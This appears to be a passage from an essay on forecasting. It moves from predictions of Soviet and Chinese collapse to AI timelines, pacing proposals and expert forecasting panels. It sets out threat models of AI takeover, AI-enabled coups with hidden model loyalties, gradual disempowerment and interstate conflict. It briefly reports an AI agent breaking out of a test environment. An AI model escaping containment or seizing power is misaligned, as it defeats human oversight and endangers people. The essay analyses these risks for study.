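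The same kind of check supported the pessimists about the Soviet Union. In the 1970s and 1980s the demographer Murray Feshbach used Soviet statistics to show that infant mortality was rising and adults were dying younger. Lipset and Bence say that no other country showed such trends. A careful reader could have known by the early 1980s that the Soviet strains were serious, but would have had good reason in 2002 to doubt some of the strains Chang described.

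But a serious strain may not be enough to bring down a government. Another reviewer in the same journal issue as Lardy agreed that China was fragile but said Chang still had to show that the fragility would soon lead to collapse. Yu-Shan Wu, a political scientist in Taipei, thought nobody could accept or reject the prediction without an explanatory framework. Even in the Soviet case, scholars still disagree about who recognized the decline. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) reexamines the charge that economists and the CIA missed it.

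Knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge how strong a driver was. Kuran notes that historians explain the Russian Revolution of 1917 by an increase in strikes, although there were far fewer strikes in the decade before it than in the decade before that. Writers on Iran blame its revolution on the fall in oil revenue after 1975, but the economic shocks of the 1970s also hurt Turkey, Brazil and India, which had no revolutions. In experiments, training reduces but does not remove people's tendency to exaggerate what they could have known beforehand. Kuran's example of how to resist this tendency is Tocqueville, whose book on the French Revolution relies almost entirely on documents written before 1789.

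One spectacular success is also weak evidence of skill, and may even count against a forecaster. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang reached this conclusion from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from The Wall Street Journal. NYU Stern, Fang's business school, explains that extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes a forecaster named Sohn, who made a celebrated call after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

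Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasters are bold and 80 are cautious, and that 5% of the troubled countries they assess collapse. The bold forecasters predict collapse for 50% of the countries that will collapse and 40% of those that won't. The cautious ones predict it for 10% and 2%. When a country does collapse, ten bold forecasters and eight cautious ones will have predicted it, so bold forecasters make up more than half of those who seem prescient, though they are only a fifth of all forecasters. But only about 6% of the bold forecasters' predictions of collapse come true, compared with 21% of the cautious ones'.

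These forecasters were chosen because they identified the right drivers but misjudged how the transition would unfold, so their cases can show how such errors arise but not how common they are. Measuring their frequency would require selecting forecasts by a rule that ignores fame and including countries that came under strain but survived. A 1969 book on the Soviet future, edited by Brzezinski, comes a little closer to this than a list of forecasters known for being right, because it includes both the six articles that treated collapse as a serious possibility and the eight that did not.

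Such a record would have to be very large. Suppose governments under a certain strain collapse in 10% of decades and other governments in 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 430 decades of government with the strain and 430 without it. That is more than forty years of history from each of the world's roughly 200 countries, and two decades in the same country are hardly independent.

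Forecasts of how a collapse unfolds would be even harder to judge, because they could be tested only against collapses that happened, and the 860 decades would contain about 65 of those. Forecasters would also have to say in advance how a collapse would unfold if one happened, and hardly any of Tetlock's questions asked for that.

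## Forecasting the speed, violence and order of transformative AI

By late 2026 many people who agreed about where AI was heading disagreed about how fast it would get there. Dan Williams (2026) separates these questions in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. People who expect superintelligence soon believe that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world. Williams notes that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. All three could be right about direction even if the changes took forty years.

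### 2027 or 2040

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published one of the most detailed forecasts of a fast transition. In the group's November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They put the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

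The change was mainly due to METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. The group then made projections in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the research speed-up gained per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
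| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from one company over about a year. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them. Most of the simple trends, however, leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, and including it would bring the dates forward. The group's dates have moved a good deal before. In April the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

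Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower transition. He debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Their dates are only partly comparable, since full automation presumably includes physical work and the AI Futures Project's milestones do not.

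Erdil's main doubt is about a "software-only singularity," in which AI does the research while the supply of chips stays the same. Better AI would use those chips more efficiently to make still better AI, and the loop would continue through many tenfold improvements before running out, perhaps squeezing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10% to 20% chance of this in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

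Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 differ enough to be a useful test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Others have moved toward Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Erdil has probably moved too, since his earlier interview with Patel opened with a section on why human-level AI would take another three decades.

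But some people with good records remain doubtful. Ramez Naam, who in 2011 forecast the rapid spread of solar power, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that no such explosion was imminent. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the dangers people debated most loudly in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast.

### Whether past diffusion is a guide

Hospitals, courts and schools might take decades to change even if Kokotajlo is right about research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could match "a country of geniuses" within a year or two, but he does not expect legislatures to keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Patel also sees a limit in the AI itself, arguing in *Responding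 to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive at work. Patel calls people naive for thinking GPT-6 could already do all office work.

The opposing argument is that capable AI would remove many of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, AI might write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, train the staff and prepare the application to the regulator. If one copy learned how to work in one hospital, its developer could send that knowledge to every other hospital the next day. New companies could also organize around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Industries that were building new plants were the first to benefit from electric motors largely because they, too, could design around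 the new technology.

How much AI can speed up adoption depends on how much of the delay is work and how much is waiting for permission. Suppose an industry would normally need ten years to adopt a technology, with six years of redesign and training and four years of waiting for regulators, insurers and courts. If AI does the redesign and training ten times as fast, adoption takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below four years.

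The history of diffusion is therefore still a good guide to medicine and law, where the same bodies will decide whether to allow AI, but a poor one to software and AI research, where a company needs hardly anyone's permission to use its own tools. Governments can also shorten the wait for approval. The US government quickly forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, and a government that feared falling behind a rival might suspend its rules just as quickly.

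AI could also become dangerous before many people use it, so slow adoption by hospitals would not protect against that danger. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still have abilities that people would have very little chance of controlling.

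### Four pictures of losing control

Writers who fear the worst from AI disagree about how it would happen. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. The institute thinks that AI will not stop at human level, and that superhuman AI will very probably pursue goals, which will very probably be the wrong ones. It expects human extinction if anyone builds such a system with today's methods. As evidence that AI could pass human level quickly, *The Problem* cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.

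Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The chance that AI actually overthrows the government should be lower, since his forecast is only about the ability to do so. He also thinks that no current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how reassuring it is that today's AI systems mostly seem nice.

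In a second scenario, people use AI to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone taking over a country has always needed many others to cooperate. In Bucharest in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, officers and soldiers who held back did much to decide the outcome. A leader with AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would not have to win them over. The paper's main concerns are AI loyal to one person, loyalties that a developer hides inside a model, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems.

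Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much quieter process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, that need weakens, and people can lose their influence without any machine or leader trying to take it. In South Africa, for example, strikes and boycotts hurt the apartheid government because the economy depended on black workers. The same strikes would have achieved little if machines had been doing the work.

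States might also fight over AI. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Christiano fears that after such a theft American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's project if it seems close to giving the rival control over them, first with cyberattacks and then possibly with strikes on data centers.

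| Picture | Likely pace | Violence | Who decides, and what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI | Days to months | Possibly everyone dies | Companies: whether AI they cannot verify may build its successors |
| Coup with AI | Weeks to years | Few deaths or many | Company heads and officials: whether models will obey one person or group |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years to decades | Perhaps none | Voters, firms and governments: whether people keep income and influence when their work is no longer needed |
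| Conflict between states | A long buildup, then sudden | Anything from sabotage to major war | Heads of government: whether to agree on limits that each side can check |

These scenarios can overlap. A stolen model could start a race between states, and the race could lead companies to take the risks that end in a takeover. Both a coup and gradual disempowerment could happen without an intelligence explosion. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), doubts that the question of whether one will happen deserves its central place in debates about safety.

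In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating such outcomes as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what AI builders and their governments choose to do. This is probably right, but it doesn't make their choices any easier to predict. The end of the Soviet Union also depended on a few people's choices, and nearly everyone misjudged them.

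### Deciding the order in advance

Several proposals from late 2026 are meant to ensure that safeguards come before more capable AI. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

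Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which they call the "closest approximation of model IQ." Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure earlier in the month. He wanted each company to promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

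In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but thought perplexity was a weak basis for a limit because it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with rewards, to teach the model to solve problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its AI this way, so Kaplan expects such a limit to push companies toward reinforcement learning.

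Amodei published his own plan on the same day as Altman and Brockman. Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day waiting period almost laughable. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous AI. The waits would then add 84 days, whereas the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. A waiting period matters more the faster AI improves, because it caps the number of generations in a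 year. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which hardly limits anyone, while 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six. Even then, Anthropic could keep using the previous model for research while it waited.

None of these plans was a binding agreement as of early December 2026. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree. A forecaster should therefore treat the order as uncertain and assign a probability to safeguards arriving before superintelligence.

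### Splitting one forecast into three

A forecaster might claim that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2030, overtake human experts within a year after that, and do so before any American law limits the use of AI to improve AI. This claim combines three forecasts: arrival, speed given arrival, and order given speed. For illustration, the forecaster might put the chance of arrival at 60% and fill in the rest as follows.

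| AI overtakes experts | Chance, given arrival | Chance that a law comes first, at that speed | Overall: law first | Overall: no law in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 40% | 20% | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| After one to five years | 35% | 50% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Later than that | 25% | 80% | 12% | 3% |

The last two columns add up to the 60% chance of arrival. The original claim is the most likely of the six paths, but it has only a 19% chance of coming true.

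The table also shows how much the order depends on speed. If transformative AI arrives, the chance that a law comes first is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8, or about 46%. If the forecaster raises the chance of the fastest speed to 70% and halves the other two, the figure drops to about 33%, even though the forecaster's view of Congress hasn't changed.

Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2029, Congress passes a law in 2030 and AI overtakes experts in 2031. The original claim is wrong, but its parts can still be scored separately. Tetlock's scoring uses squared errors, so lower is better. The forecaster scores 0.16 for arrival and 0.16 for the 40% chance of the fastest speed. The 50% chance of a law coming first scores 0.25, no better than a coin toss. So the forecaster was fairly good on arrival and speed but had no idea about the order, and can work on that.

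Splitting the forecast also helps to locate disagreements. Erdil's 20% could mean that he thinks automated research is unlikely by 2029, or likely but with an explosion unlikely to follow. His explanation suggests he doubts the explosion more. Kokotajlo has to be confident about both. If he gave them equal chances, each would have to be at least 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

### Conditions, scenarios and early signs

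Many AI forecasts depend on a condition, which should be precise enough that everyone can tell whether it was met. Lifland and colleagues assume no "substantial deliberate slowdown." If superhuman AI researchers have not appeared by 2028, the group could reasonably say that a slowdown had voided the forecast, but it would have to decide now whether Anthropic's six-week delay counts. Without a definition, the condition could become another "off on timing" excuse like those Tetlock heard from political experts. A fair definition might require every leading company to stop frontier training for at least six months.

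Scenarios need probabilities too. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which companies slow down and one in which they race, and describes itself as only one of many possible futures. Readers would have learned more if it had given the probability of each ending and of neither. The probability of neither should be large, because even a careful set of scenarios can miss what happens. In June 1991, American intelligence analysts wrote four careful scenarios for the Soviet Union, and none included a complete breakup with little violence.

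An early sign is useful only if the rival forecasts disagree about how likely it is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Together, the measurements of AI's share of research and of computing power bear on the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo. If AI did more of the research and progress sped up while computing power stayed flat, the software-only loop would look much more plausible.

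Suppose such a result were three times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it was not. Someone who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 3 to 4, or 43%, and someone who started at 50% would move to 75%. They would still disagree, but both would have moved a long way on evidence they had agreed in advance to count. The data behind the result would have to come from the companies, which have reasons to skew it, so outside evaluators such as METR would need to check it.

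The most useful question about the pacing plans is who would have to act and what they would gain. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. When an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, which the company says it did "at a real competitive cost," as Constantin reports. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also note that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable AI. Competition and national interest would both give a company close to its limit a reason to cross it.

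Kuran's thresholds also apply here. Suppose five companies will pause once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others have paused, respectively. All five will pause. But if the company waiting for one other waits for two instead, only one company will pause. A forecaster who wants to know whether pacing will work should ask each company how many rivals would have to pause first, and whether it could check that they had. Amalrik did something like this when he asked what Communist officials in the Soviet republics stood to gain, and it led to his best prediction.

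### What the expert panels have found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 people, about half superforecasters and half specialists. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2% and 0.4%. Months of argument, with prizes for persuading others, hardly narrowed the gap.

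Both groups underestimated how capable AI would become. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. This is only a limited reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of danger, because someone can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right that it will not kill people.

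A follow-up in 2023 paired eleven people who were worried about AI with eleven who were not. By the end, the two groups' median estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. Their median estimates of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at about 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when AI would go badly rather than whether it would. The researchers also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together, but the best one would have closed only about 5% of the gap.

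In 2025 the institute began a panel of several hundred computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy experts, who answer new questions every month. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best description. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer, and develops cures for cancer on its own. The panel answered before AI's rapid advances in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, so its views may now be quite different.

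Having a later panel decide is a sensible way to score a question about the character of a change, since no official statistic will settle it. But the rapid world combines several developments that need not happen together. By late 2026, for example, AI had overtaken nearly everyone at mathematics but had not cured cancer. The 2022 questions instead specify too little, because they count deaths without asking how people die. A war between states over AI and a takeover by AI could produce the same answer, and the questions would miss gradual disempowerment, which might kill nobody.

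### A change without precedent

Many people who expect rapid change reject using past transitions to forecast AI, because no earlier transition involved a technology that could do research, give advice, carry out orders and help to design its own successor. Electricity never improved itself, and no government in 1989 could copy its soldiers. If AI is new in the ways that matter most, the record of past transitions may be a poor guide.

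This objection is partly right. Past cases are the weakest evidence where AI would replace the people whose choices decided them. A forecaster should not count on troops refusing to fire if machines have replaced them, or on strikes if employers no longer need the workers. The cases are much better evidence about legislators, insurers, generals and company heads, who will still be making decisions, at least at first. They will decide whether to slow down, whom to trust with the most capable systems and whether to strike a rival first, with the same fears and poor information as their predecessors.

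The past cases are also evidence of how forecasters go wrong, and forecasters have not changed. Someone who correctly identifies a powerful driver, whether the rifle, the bomber or the falling price of solar panels, tends to write one story about where it leads and be too sure of it. If no past case resembles AI, there is even less evidence for any one story about it. That is as much a reason for Kokotajlo to be less sure of 2027 as it is for Narayanan and Kapoor not to count on decades.
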